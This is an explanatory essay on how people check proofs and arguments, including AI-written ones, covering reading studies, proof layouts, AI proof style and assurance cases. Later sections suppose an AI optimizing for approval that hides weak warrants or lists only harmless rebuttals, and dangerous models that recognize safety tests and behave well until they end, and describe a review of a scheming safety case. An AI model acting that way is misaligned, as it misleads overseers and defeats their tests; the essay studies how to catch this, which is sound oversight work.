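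Inglis and Alcock looked more closely at an argument that there are infinitely many primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. One line contains the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. A reader who tried small numbers would soon find the counterexample 9, whose only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it.

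On this argument, the researchers counted how often a reader looked at a line, went back to the one before and then returned, which they took as a sign that the reader was searching for a warrant. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at steps that needed a warrant than at steps that did not, and students did it 5.0 more times. Six steps needed a warrant and only two did not, so part of the gap between the groups may arise because mathematicians move between lines more in general. Eye movements also can't show whether a reader found the warrant.

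The recordings contradicted mathematicians' accounts of how they read. Several of Weber's participants said that they first skim a proof for the overall picture and then go back for the details. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who had interviewed other mathematicians, called this "zooming out". Inglis and Alcock reasoned that someone who skims should reach the last line early. On average, mathematicians first looked at it after half of their reading time, and students after about two thirds. One mathematician told the researchers that she normally scans a proof first, but her eye movements did not fit this.

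Weber and Mejía-Ramos later debated the question with Inglis and Alcock. An average of 50% could come from a few people who skimmed and many who did not. The proofs were also short enough to fit on a screen, and Inglis and Alcock accept that mathematicians may read research papers differently. Weber observed that mathematicians check a proof's structure first, which they can do without skimming because the opening lines are often enough to recognize the method. Readers probably need an overview of a long AI-written proof, but these experiments don't show how experts get one.

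### Stating the warrant

Inglis and Alcock suggest two changes to how authors write proofs. Authors could replace some symbols with words, such as "3 | n²" with "3 is a divisor of n²", so that students pay more attention to the logic. They could also state more of their warrants, so that readers only have to decide whether each one is valid.

The argument about multiples of 3 shows why the second change could help people catch errors. With its warrant stated, the last line would read "3 divides n × n and 3 is prime, so 3 divides n". Someone making the false argument about multiples of 4 would have to write that 4 is prime, or that any number dividing a product divides one of its factors. A reader can refute either statement much more easily than they can notice a missing warrant.

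Inglis and Alcock warn that readers may think less about a text that leaves them nothing to infer, and that extra detail could distract more advanced readers. They did not test either change. Their experiment compared people reading the same text, so we can't use it to estimate how much a rewritten proof would help.

### Explaining each step to oneself

Another approach is to change how people read. In self-explanation, readers explain to themselves, as they read, why each step holds and how it fits the rest. In 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked students to do this with chapters on Newtonian mechanics, then gave them 19 problems. The more successful students, who solved 82% of the problems on average, had produced more self-explanations than the less successful ones, who solved 46%. This could just mean that better students explain more, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues had some 13- and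 14-year-olds explain a text about blood circulation to themselves while others read it twice. Those who explained it learned more.

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, applied self-explanation to proofs. In their training, students learn to identify the main ideas in each line and to explain the line using earlier parts of the proof or what they already know. They then see this done for one proof and practice on another. A Loughborough University guide describes a booklet version that takes about 20 minutes. The booklet also teaches students to distinguish self-explanation from paraphrasing a line or commenting on whether they understand it, which are less useful.

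For example, one practice proof shows that there is no smallest positive number. It begins with the assumption that r is the smallest and defines m as half of r. The next statement is that m is greater than 0 and less than r.

| Type of comment | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "So m is between 0 and r." |
| Monitoring | "OK, that makes sense." |
| Self-explanation | "Half of a positive number is positive and smaller, so m is a positive number below r, but r was meant to be the smallest." |

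In the first experiment, 76 mathematics undergraduates worked through either the training or a text on the history of right-angled triangles. Both groups then studied a proof that there are infinitely many primes leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4. They went through it again line by line, saying aloud whatever helped them understand it. Trained students gave an average of 11.5 explanations, compared with 5.8 in the other group. They gave an average of 6.0 explanations based on a definition, theorem or idea that the proof left unstated, compared with 3.2. The researchers conclude that the training roughly doubled the number of these unstated warrants that students inferred.

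Trained students also scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a 14-question comprehension test, so the average trained student would outscore about 83% of the untrained ones. This is a large effect for 20 minutes of training. Both groups had talked through the proof, so the benefit did not come from speaking aloud.

The second experiment tracked students' eye movements as they read one proof before and another after either the training or the history text. Training made students look longer at each point, which Hodds and colleagues interpret as greater mental engagement. It also made them move their attention around the proof more often. Moving around more made them more like the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study, but it is unclear whether looking longer did, because students in that study spent longer on each look at a formula than the mathematicians did.

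In the third experiment, students studied the training by themselves for 15 minutes during a lecture, while a control group read about study habits. The trained students understood a proof better immediately afterwards, and still did better on another proof 20 days later.

Self-explanation has wider support. *Self-Explanation*, a newsletter article on workplace training, mentions two meta-analyses that favor the method. But Matthews and Rittle-Johnson found in 2009 that prompting children to explain added nothing when the children were also taught the underlying concepts. Mathematical proofs may suit the method unusually well. Nearly every line follows from something the reader has seen or could look up, so there is usually an explanation to find.

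### Understanding a proof and finding its errors

The test in the first experiment covered seven aspects of comprehension, including the meaning of terms, the reasons for particular steps and the overall method. All the questions were about a correct proof. Hodds and colleagues' results therefore show that self-explanation training improves comprehension, but not whether it helps people catch errors.

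There is some reason to expect that self-explanation training would help students find errors. Hodds and colleagues suspect that students can reason correctly when they try, but miss errors because they read carelessly. In a 2009 study by Weber that they cite, students rarely spent more than two minutes on an argument, and some accepted an argument even after finding a logical flaw in it. Training that makes students stop at every line should reduce this carelessness.

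Yet a reader who tries to explain why a step holds has already assumed that it does. One of Weber's mathematicians reached the gap in the argument about multiples of 3, filled it himself with a correct rule about primes, and accepted the argument. A less knowledgeable reader might fill a gap with a false rule. In Hodds and colleagues' first experiment, training did not significantly reduce the number of false explanations students gave.

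In one version of the training materials, the practice proof about the smallest positive number contains a small example of this problem. It includes the claim that r is less than every positive number s. The claim should be that r is less than or equal to s, because r is itself a positive number and is not less than itself. The slip does not damage the proof, and most readers who understand the argument will correct it without noticing. An overseer reading an AI's proof could also correct a slip without noticing when the slip does matter.

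A different instruction might avoid this. Readers could name the rule that a step relies on and then look for a case where the rule fails, instead of explaining why the step is true. Inglis and Alcock proposed something close to this when they called for training in all three parts of checking a warrant. Neither their experiment nor Hodds and colleagues' tested such an instruction.

Readers could also practice on flawed arguments. Some textbooks ask students to grade short "proofs", but Selden and Selden note that most of these contain exactly one planted error. They recommend real student work, which is messier. Research on worked examples with errors, including a 2007 study by Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl, indicates that the benefit depends on how much learners already know and on whether the errors are marked. Marking also matters for overseers because a learner who studies a marked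 error finds out why it is wrong but gets no practice in finding it. The smaller benefit of incorrect examples in Barbieri and colleagues' meta-analysis was in mathematics performance, not skill at spotting errors.

### Whether people read an AI's explanation at all

The students in these studies knew that a researcher wanted them to read, but people using AI advice often read much less. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people on an online research platform to predict which university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants saw data such as grades and debts, made a first choice, received an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most participants also saw highlighting, a bar chart or text explaining which facts had influenced the suggestion.

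The researchers had planned to compare these formats but changed their plans when they saw how little time people spent on the explanations. Among the 283 participants they analyzed, the median time between seeing the suggestion and making a final choice was 5.9 seconds, and in 44.8% of cases it was under 5 seconds. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation to choose the option that was plainly wrong. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction.

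That figure probably exaggerates how little people read in general. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest of the 15 cases, the AI agreed with the first choice of everyone who saw it, and the researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. But throughout the experiment, people took only about half as long over their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, so an error that the person and the AI share gets the least attention.

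Participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% afterwards. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. These figures measure error detection, and they show that participants had only a limited ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

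More reading time did not lead to better decisions. Final choices made in under 2 seconds were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably spent longer on harder cases, so this does not mean that reading made their decisions worse. Text explanations held people's attention longest, for about four times as long as when there was no explanation. But among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw text switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%).

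### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing design makes people think about a problem before they accept a system's advice. One way is to have them record their own answer first, as Spillner and colleagues did. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared three cognitive forcing designs with an ordinary display of AI suggestions and explanations. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary, the forcing designs reduced overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) more than the ordinary display did, but participants liked them less. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore tend to reject the designs that reduced overreliance most.

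Forcing people to commit to an answer can also make them stubborn. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed. Stubbornness protects people from bad advice but makes them ignore good advice. Participants kept a wrong answer in about half of the cases where the AI had suggested the right one.

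Recording an answer before seeing the AI's suits decisions that people can make unaided, but someone checking an advanced proof usually can't write their own to compare. They could instead write down the warrant they think a step needs before the system reveals the one it used. A mismatch would show them where to look more closely. This would take longer than ordinary reading, and the forcing experiments suggest that many people would dislike it.

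## Ways of laying out a written proof

Most proofs in journals and textbooks are linear. The author starts from the assumptions and makes one statement after another in ordinary prose until reaching the conclusion. Readers have to work out which earlier statements each new one depends on, and often which rule connects them. Since the 1980s, mathematicians, computer scientists and teachers have proposed layouts that give readers more of this information.

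### One false proof in two layouts

Consider the claim that if 12 divides n², then 12 divides n (n is a positive whole number). It is false, because 12 divides 36, the square of 6, but does not divide 6. A linear proof of it might read:

> Suppose that 12 divides n². Since 12 = 3 × 4, both 3 and 4 divide n², and therefore both divide n. As 3 and 4 have no common factor, their product also divides n. So 12 divides n.

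The word "therefore" depends on the unstated warrant that if d divides n², then d divides n. This holds for every n only when d has no repeated prime factor, so it is true for 3, which is prime, but not for 4, which is 2 × 2. A reader who thinks of 3 first may accept the step. The next sentence of the proof correctly justifies its conclusion, which makes the whole proof look careful.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1993), in *How to Write a Proof*, proposed numbering every step and putting a reason beneath it. If the reason itself takes several steps, the author indents them under the step they support. Each proof, at every level, ends with "Q.E.D.", which stands for whatever that proof was supposed to establish. In this layout, the false proof might look like this:

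- Assume: 12 divides n². Prove: 12 divides n.
- Step 1: 3 divides n², and 4 divides n².
  - Reason: the assumption, since 12 = 3 × 4.
- Step 2: 3 divides n, and 4 divides n.
  - Step 2.1: For all positive whole numbers d and n, if d divides n², then d divides n.
    - Reason: ?
  - Step 2.2: Q.E.D.
    - Reason: steps 1 and 2.1, with d = 3 and then d = 4.
- Step 3: Q.E.D.
  - Reason: step 2, since 3 and 4 have no common factor.

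A reader can test step 2.1 without following the rest of the proof. If d is 4 and n is 2, the step is false, because 4 divides 4 but not 2. The author might notice the error before anyone else sees the proof, because they have no reason to write under step 2.1. The assumption implies only that 6 divides n.

An author could still leave out step 2.1 by writing only "by step 1" under step 2, or by proving the case of 3 correctly and saying that the case of 4 is similar. Lamport does not accept "this case is similar to the previous one". He tells authors to find a general step that covers both cases, which here would be step 2.1. His rule of thumb is to expand a proof until the lowest-level statements are obvious, and then expand it by one more level.

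This advice works for authors who want to find their own mistakes. An AI rewarded in training for winning approval might learn to give only "by step 1" as a reason, so an organization that adopted the layout would need a stricter requirement, such as having the AI state in full the general rule behind every reason.

Lamport also limits which earlier steps a reason can cite. The proof of step 3.3.4 can use steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not step 2.4.1. Step 2.4.1 may depend on a temporary assumption, such as that n is even, which no longer applies at step 3.3.4. In prose, it can be hard to tell where a temporary assumption ends. With numbered steps, a simple program could find citations that break the rule, even if it couldn't check the mathematics.

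### Errors found by rewriting proofs

Lamport's later essay *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011) rewrites a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem is that a function increases on an interval if its slope is positive throughout. Spivak starts with two points a < b in the interval, but their existence can't be proved, because his definition allows an interval to contain a single point or none.

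Spivak's proof takes any two points a < b and ends by showing that the function is greater at b than at a. It leaves readers to work out that this proves the theorem because it is the definition of an increasing function. Lamport fixed this by adding a first step, which says that it is enough to assume a < b and show that the function is greater at b. He also found that the proof relied on a theorem from 36 pages earlier without mentioning it. A mathematician would fill in these gaps easily, but Spivak was writing for first-year students.

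Lamport found more serious errors in other proofs. In about 1973, he was preparing a class on the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. He had expanded a half-page proof from a well-known textbook by John Kelley to five pages when he realized it was wrong. Two decades later, he wanted to show an incorrect proof in a lecture. He reread Kelley's proof many times without finding the error, but he found it within minutes when he started rewriting the proof in his own layout.

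Lamport and Martín Abadi also rewrote proofs from one of their own papers. The original proofs had convinced them and presumably the referees, but almost all had serious mistakes, although the theorems were true. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched a convincing proof on a blackboard, then discovered that the result was false when they tried to write the proof out in the new layout.

These are one researcher's recollections, with no comparison group. Any careful rewriting might have exposed some of the errors, and Lamport first caught Kelley's mistake by expanding the proof in the usual way. Using the layout also doesn't guarantee success. Another mathematician tried it on Kelley's proof and missed the error, then found it, after hours of work, when he typed up his work for Lamport to read.

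The person who rewrites a proof may also benefit more than the person who reads the result. An overseer who receives a hierarchical proof from an AI gets explicit claims to test, but misses the experience of looking for a reason and failing to find one. Overseers could get some of that experience by writing out the steps of a doubtful passage themselves.

Lamport wrote in 1993 that as many as a third of published mathematics papers might contain mistakes. He later explained in *Errors in Proofs* that this estimate came from 51 reviews of published papers by one mathematician, George Bergman, who had read the papers carefully and found errors in about 17 of them. Lamport counted a paper as mistaken if a proof or result in it contained any incorrect statement that its author had believed. The sample is too small to give an error rate for all of mathematics.

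Opinions of Lamport's layout vary. He reported that readers checking for errors much preferred it to conventional proofs, while those who wanted to skim were less happy. One referee found a set of long proofs in this layout tedious and said they did not separate trivial manipulations from surprising ideas. The editor agreed to publish the proofs as an online appendix. None of the original reviewers had read them, so the editor found another referee, who called the layout very helpful for long proofs when read from the top down. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport recalls that when he first presented the idea, many in the audience accused him of taking the fun out of mathematics.

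### Reading from the top down

Uri Leron had proposed a different layout in 1983. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, describe it and reproduce his example, a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The numbers 3, 7 and 11 are primes of this kind. Leron divided the proof into levels:

- Level 1 gives the plan. Suppose there are only finitely many of these primes. Construct a number M that none of them divides, but that has a prime factor of the same kind. This factor is a prime missing from the list, which is a contradiction.
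- A passage between levels, which Leron called an elevator, explains how to choose M. Multiplying all the listed primes together, then by 4, and adding 1 doesn't work, because the result may have no factor of the right kind. Adding 3 doesn't work either, because 3 is on the list and divides the result. The solution is to add 3 but leave 3 out of the product.
- Level 2 shows that this M has both of the required properties.
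- Level 3 proves a fact used in level 2, that multiplying numbers that leave remainder 1 gives another number that leaves remainder 1.

In the linear version, the formula for M appears in the fourth line without explanation.

A reader who starts with level 1 can check whether the plan would prove the theorem if every part of it worked. This should help catch errors such as proving the converse of a claim. It would not catch the error in the false proof about 12, where the plan is to show that 3 and 4 both divide n and conclude that 12 does too. That plan is good, but one part of it is impossible to carry out, so an overseer who read only level 1 and trusted the rest would accept the proof.

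Leron wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove his claims about the layout. Later authors still recommended the layout, and some wrote as if its benefits were established. Fuller and colleagues found no experiments supporting it, so they ran their own.

The study began with interviews, in which five of the six students in the main group complained that the proofs written in levels "jumped around". Nine of the twelve students in a pilot study had the same complaint. One student drew arrows from the claims in level 1 to their proofs in level 2. The problem resembles the split-attention effect. Lamport puts the details directly under each step, which avoids this problem but pushes the main steps apart. On a screen, software can hide the details until the reader asks for them.

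Fuller and colleagues then recruited 300 third- and fourth-year mathematics students from 50 highly ranked US departments for an online experiment. Each student read either Leron's proof about primes or a calculus proof that zero is the only solution to an equation. They randomly assigned students to a linear version or a version in levels. Students could not look back at the proof while they answered questions about it. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly.

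| Question | Calculus proof, linear | Calculus proof, levels | Prime proof, linear | Prime proof, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better summary | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Adapting the idea to a new problem | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Justifications within the proof | 85 | 84 | 54 | 40 |
| Applying the proof to a diagram or example | 69 | 78 | 91 | 63 |

Only two of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Students who read the calculus proof in levels were better at choosing a summary, and those who read the prime proof in levels were worse at applying it to an example. With nine comparisons, one of these results could easily be due to chance. The benefit for summaries is unsurprising, because level 1 is a summary. For the prime proof, the correct answer to the summary question closely resembled level 1.

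Answering the questions about justification comes closest to what an overseer does, and the new layout did not help students do this. Every question was about a correct proof, so the experiment did not measure how well students find errors. The conditions also put the new layout at a disadvantage, because Leron had recommended it for long, complicated proofs and these were short. The students also had years of practice with linear proofs and none with proofs arranged in levels.

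Of the students who saw an explanation of the layout before they read the proof, 33 liked the layout and 21 did not. Among students who had no explanation, 20 liked it and 37 did not. The explanation made no significant difference to how well students answered the questions, and about the same share of each group said they fully understood the proof.

### Proofs that use one example

A generic proof presents the argument for a general claim using one representative case. *Generic Proving* (Leron and Zaslavsky, 2013) uses 36 to show that every perfect square has an odd number of factors. It lists all the ways to write 36 as a product of two numbers: 1 × 36, 2 × 18, 3 × 12, 4 × 9 and 6 × 6. The first four products give two factors each, and the last gives only one, which makes nine. The same thing happens with any other square, because exactly one of its products is a number times itself.

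Leron and Zaslavsky prefer 36 to 169 as an example because 169 has only three factors, too few to show the pattern clearly. But they warn that some things that "just happen" in a well-chosen example would need a proof in general.

They illustrate this with a rule that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 7. The rule sends 1 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 2, and 2 back to 1. It leaves 4 where it is and swaps 5 and 7, so every number belongs to a loop that returns to its starting point. A student following the example may not wonder why 2 goes back to 1 and not to 6, which would leave 1 outside the loop. It can't go to 6 because 1 already does, and a rearrangement can't send two numbers to the same place. The general proof depends on this fact, but someone could work through the whole example without using it.

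A dishonest or careless author could exploit this weakness. To illustrate the false claim about 12, they might choose n = 24. Everything in the example would be true, since 12 divides 24² = 576, both 3 and 4 divide 24, and so does 12. If the reader chose the number instead, half of the numbers whose squares are divisible by 12, including 6 and 18, would refute the claim. An overseer could therefore ask an AI to repeat its argument with a case the overseer picks.

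Few studies have tested generic proofs. Fuller and colleagues describe an experiment by Aliza Malek and Nitsa Movshovitz-Hadar in which students who read generic versions of non-routine proofs did better on a comprehension test. However, only three or four students read these versions. In *Do Generic Proofs Improve Proof Comprehension?* (2020), Lew, Weber and Mejía Ramos noted that there was still little research on whether students understand generic proofs.

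### Proofs with a commentary

Authors can also keep a linear proof as it is and add a commentary. Lara Alcock, a mathematics education researcher, designed electronic proofs, or e-Proofs, for a university course in real analysis. *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) describes one with ten screens. Each screen shows the whole proof but greys out some lines and uses boxes and arrows to draw attention to others. Students can play a short recording that explains the highlighted part, as often as they like.

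The design follows standard advice on reducing cognitive load by moving some information from text to speech, dividing the explanation into small parts and indicating where to look. The 38 students surveyed on the course liked it, giving an average rating equivalent to about 26 out of 32.

Roy and colleagues gave 21 students an e-Proof and 28 students the same proof on paper, with no commentary. Both groups studied it for 15 minutes and then did about equally well on a comprehension test marked out of 18. When they took the test again two weeks later, the average score had fallen by 2.8 points in the e-Proof group and 1.3 points in the paper group. Fuller and colleagues report that other students in the same project, who had heard the proof in a lecture, did significantly better than the e-Proof group on both tests.

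To find out why the e-Proofs worked poorly, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 34 students as they read two ordinary proofs and then two e-Proofs. The students spent most time on the same lines in both formats, although Alcock had hoped the e-Proofs would direct them to important lines that they might otherwise neglect. For some proofs, the commentary made them spend even longer on the lines that already got the most attention.

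The researchers also measured how long students' eyes paused at each point, since longer pauses suggest more mental effort. The average pause was 301 milliseconds for ordinary proofs and 300 for e-Proofs while the recording was playing, but 287 for e-Proofs while it was not. Roy and colleagues suggest that students relied on the commentary and made less effort when reading on their own. The difference is small. Every student also read the ordinary proofs first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the gap between ordinary proofs and silent e-Proofs, though it would less easily explain the gap between e-Proofs with and without sound.

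An overseer who has to decide today may not care about remembering a proof in two weeks. It would matter more if commentary led the overseer to put less effort into reading the proof, especially if the same AI wrote both. One of Alcock's recordings tells students that a calculation "is simpler than it looks", which is true and helpful in that case, but a commentary could be just as reassuring about a false step. Roy and colleagues' tests, like Fuller and colleagues', used only correct proofs.

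### What mathematicians advise

Mathematicians have long advised one another on how to write, mostly from experience, and their advice sometimes conflicts. Paul Halmos reports in *How to Write Mathematics* that friends who read the essay disagreed about whether it needed more concrete examples and whether it was too long or might need more. One friend mentioned breaking up long proofs as a traditional and effective way to make them less tedious.

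Authors often break up a proof using lemmas, smaller results that they state and prove separately. In 1981, the computer scientists Netty van Gasteren and Edsger Dijkstra recommended stating and using a lemma before proving it. According to a blog post by egdaylight, they called a lemma's statement a "logical firewall". Someone studying how an argument uses a lemma doesn't need to know how to prove it, and thinking about both at once is an unnecessary burden. They also suggested postponing each definition until the reader needs it.

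This advice fits what psychologists know about working memory. It should also make proofs easier to check, because a lemma includes all its own assumptions, so one person can check the lemma while another checks the argument that uses it. If the false proof about 12 stated its hidden rule as a lemma, someone could refute the rule without seeing the rest of the proof.

Lamport agrees that authors should divide their arguments, but objects to turning every supporting argument into a lemma, because the interesting results would be lost among the others. He would nest the details under the steps they support. He also recommends explaining the main idea in a short informal sketch before a proof, or before any difficult part of it.

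Other mathematicians care more about intuition. Fuller and colleagues cite William Thurston among those who argue that formal notation and jargon can intimidate even mathematicians, and that formal proofs conceal the ideas that led to them. Leron's elevators are meant to put those ideas back. In the interviews, five of the 18 students appreciated the explanation of the reasoning behind the proof. Three did not, and one of them said it made the argument "sound like a story, not a proof".

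The trials give only weak support to either kind of advice. They suggest that a summary helps readers recognize the main idea, but not that it helps them follow the details. An overseer probably needs both a sketch and explicit steps. The sketch shows what the proof is meant to do, but each step still needs its own justification, even if the sketch is persuasive.

### How AI models write proofs

Some mathematicians complain that AI-generated proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for systematic differences between AI and human proofs. They had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, an ancient Greek work in which each result builds on earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

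For every proposition, a model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: the definitions, Euclid's basic assumptions and all earlier propositions. It did not receive the human proof. The researchers then compared the model's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid.

They measured similarity by dividing the number of citations that two proofs share by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites A, B and C, and another cites B, C and D, they share two out of four, for a similarity of 0.5. The average similarity was about 0.68 between two Opus proofs of the same proposition and about 0.37 between an Opus proof and the human proof. The first figure comes from comparing a model with itself, so it partly reflects that model's habits. Comparisons between different models showed the same pattern overall.

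| Source | Average words per proof | Total citations | Share of citations to definitions and basic assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 314 | 1,889 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | about 3,575 per run | about 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | over 4,900 | about 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | over 4,900 | about 48% |

Li and colleagues describe the AI style as "building from the ground up". The models often went back to definitions and basic assumptions where Euclid cites a proposition he has already proved that covers the same steps. One example is the proposition that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. The human proof cites three earlier propositions and argues by contradiction, while the AI proof cites none of them and works directly from the definition of equal ratios.

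Some of the difference arises because the researchers told the models to list everything they used, while the human text leaves many definitions and assumptions unmentioned. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same path as Euclid's but with more or less detailed citations, and about 27% took a different path. Even when the researchers counted only citations to other propositions, the models tended to cite earlier ones than Euclid did.

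Bypassing an established result could make a proof harder to follow. A reader who knows the result can hold it in working memory as a single item, but has to follow each step if the AI proves it again from definitions. The proof of the result is also no longer kept separate from its use. Where Opus's proofs and the human proofs took different paths, at least one citation found only in Opus's proof depended on another such citation in 77% of cases. The figure was 30% for citations found only in the human proof. Readers of the AI proofs may therefore have more relationships to keep track of.

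Length alone is a poor guide to this burden. GPT-6 Astra's proofs were only about a fifth longer than the human ones but had more than two and a half times as many citations. They had one citation about every 35 words, compared with roughly every 77 in the human proofs, so a reader who looked up every citation would have to stop much more often.

A beginner might prefer the AI style. Someone who has never seen the three propositions about ratios would have to learn or trust them before accepting Euclid's proof, but could check the AI's version from one definition. Li and colleagues suggest that the structure of AI proofs may explain why people find them hard to follow. They did not test readers, so their study leaves open whether readers would catch more errors in one style or the other.

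The errors in the AI proofs suggest a limit to any layout that presents a proof as separate steps. Experts confirmed 26 errors in the 1,395 Opus proofs. The first check, by an AI judge, had missed 11 of these, which a second check found by looking for geometric contradictions, such as a point that has to be in two places at once. Each step in such a proof can look correct by itself, even though no diagram could satisfy all the steps together. Drawing the diagram would be a better test than rereading the steps. The checks found no errors in the proofs by the two newer models.

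Asking a model to write more like a mathematician may not be enough. When Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its citations barely changed. Giving it easier access to the statements of earlier theorems made its citations slightly more like Euclid's, but 42% to 48% were still to definitions and basic assumptions. Training on human proofs might work better, though the researchers have not tried it. People can also rewrite an AI's proof themselves, as mathematicians did in 2026 with an OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture.

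## Laying out arguments that rest on evidence

Unlike a valid proof, most arguments that an overseer reads can have true assumptions and a false conclusion. For example, an AI may argue that a program works because it passed its tests, or that a new model is safe because nobody could make it misbehave.

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* gives a typical example from safety engineering, which argues that because the engineers searched properly for hazards and dealt with every hazard they found, they have dealt with every hazard. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, as an accident involving an unknown hazard would show. Changing the first premise to "the engineers found every hazard" makes the argument deductive but only moves the doubt to the new premise, which someone then has to establish.

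### Claims, data, warrants and rebuttals

Toulmin, who introduced the term "warrant", proposed a general layout for arguments of this kind. Suppose an AI has rewritten a hospital's program for calculating doses and recommends installing it:

- **Claim:** The new program calculates doses correctly.
- **Data:** It gave the same dose as the old program for 10,000 past patients.
- **Warrant:** A program that agrees with the old one on past patients will be correct for future patients.
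- **Rebuttal:** This fails if the old program was wrong, or if future patients differ from past ones, for example because the hospital is opening a children's ward.

Anyone can check the data by running both programs again. The doubtful part is the warrant, the assumption that the data support the claim, and the AI would leave it out if it reported only that the program had passed 10,000 tests. An AI optimizing for approval might also list only rebuttals that don't weaken its argument, so it would be safer to have someone else write them.

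An argument map is a diagram with the main claim at the top and lines connecting it to the reasons below. A good map distinguishes reasons that work only together from reasons that support the claim separately. Suppose the claim is that a new program calculates drug doses correctly. "The old program was right" and "the new program agrees with it" work only together, because neither supports the claim if the other is false. If a pharmacist also calculated 200 doses by hand and got the same results as the new program, that would be a separate reason that still counted if the old program turned out to be wrong.

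### How doubts combine

Suppose a claim depends on ten steps, all of them necessary, and each has a 95% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. A reader who checked the steps one at a time would find nothing alarming, even though the argument has about a 40% chance of failing. For the whole argument to have a 95% chance of being right, each step would need about a 99.5% chance.

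If an argument depends on ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If the steps tend to fail together, that chance rises towards 95%. Even if the steps are not independent, it can't fall below 50%, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the ten 5% chances of failure.

When several tests each support a claim, the argument is weaker if the tests tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI models are dangerous, and a safety test passes every safe model but also 200 of the dangerous ones. With three such tests, only 8 dangerous models would pass all three if the tests' mistakes were independent, compared with 200 if the tests all missed the same models.

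Now suppose that 150 of the dangerous models can recognize any of these tests and behave well until it is over, so they pass all three. Each test also misses 50 of the other 850 dangerous models, but if those mistakes are independent, almost none of the 850 pass every test.

| Evidence | Dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 200 | 2.2% |
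| Three independent tests | 8 | 0.09% |
| Three tests with a shared flaw | 150 | 1.6% |

The three flawed tests are only slightly better than one. An overseer who thought they were independent would estimate the danger at about 1 in 1,100, when it is really about 1 in 60.

A tree diagram would look the same in both cases, with three boxes under the claim. To show the difference, the author has to add the assumption that models behave the same way when they recognize a test, and connect it to all three boxes. The overseer can then also see what evidence to ask for next. A fourth test with the same flaw would still miss all 150 models, but a different check that caught half of them would leave 75.

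### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a property such as safety or security when put to a particular use. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces safety cases to a British committee in the 1970s. The committee concluded that rules that prescribed specific precautions encouraged people to comply without thinking and soon went out of date. Britain therefore began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions.

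To build a case, a writer divides the main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. *Combining software evidence* (2005) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and the strategy for dividing a claim, such as dealing with one hazard at a time. Another symbol marks a claim that still needs support. Some writers also attach defeaters, which are stated reasons for doubting a step.

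In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument had two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also have basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances.
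- Tests showed that the model did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the argument by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Because the case stated the first branch as a separate claim, the reviewers could challenge it without repeating any tests. They looked for severe harm that had involved no stealth, and cited the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty code. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

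On the second branch, they found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model was not very stealthy in DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the ability to act stealthily in real use. They also judged the stealth tests "less independent than the raw count suggests". They did not estimate the strength of the evidence numerically, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped.

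The review doesn't show how much the structured method contributed. The team had noticed many of the problems on first reading, before the structured analysis began, and the review had no comparison group. The reviewers had also just studied the method, which may have influenced what they noticed.

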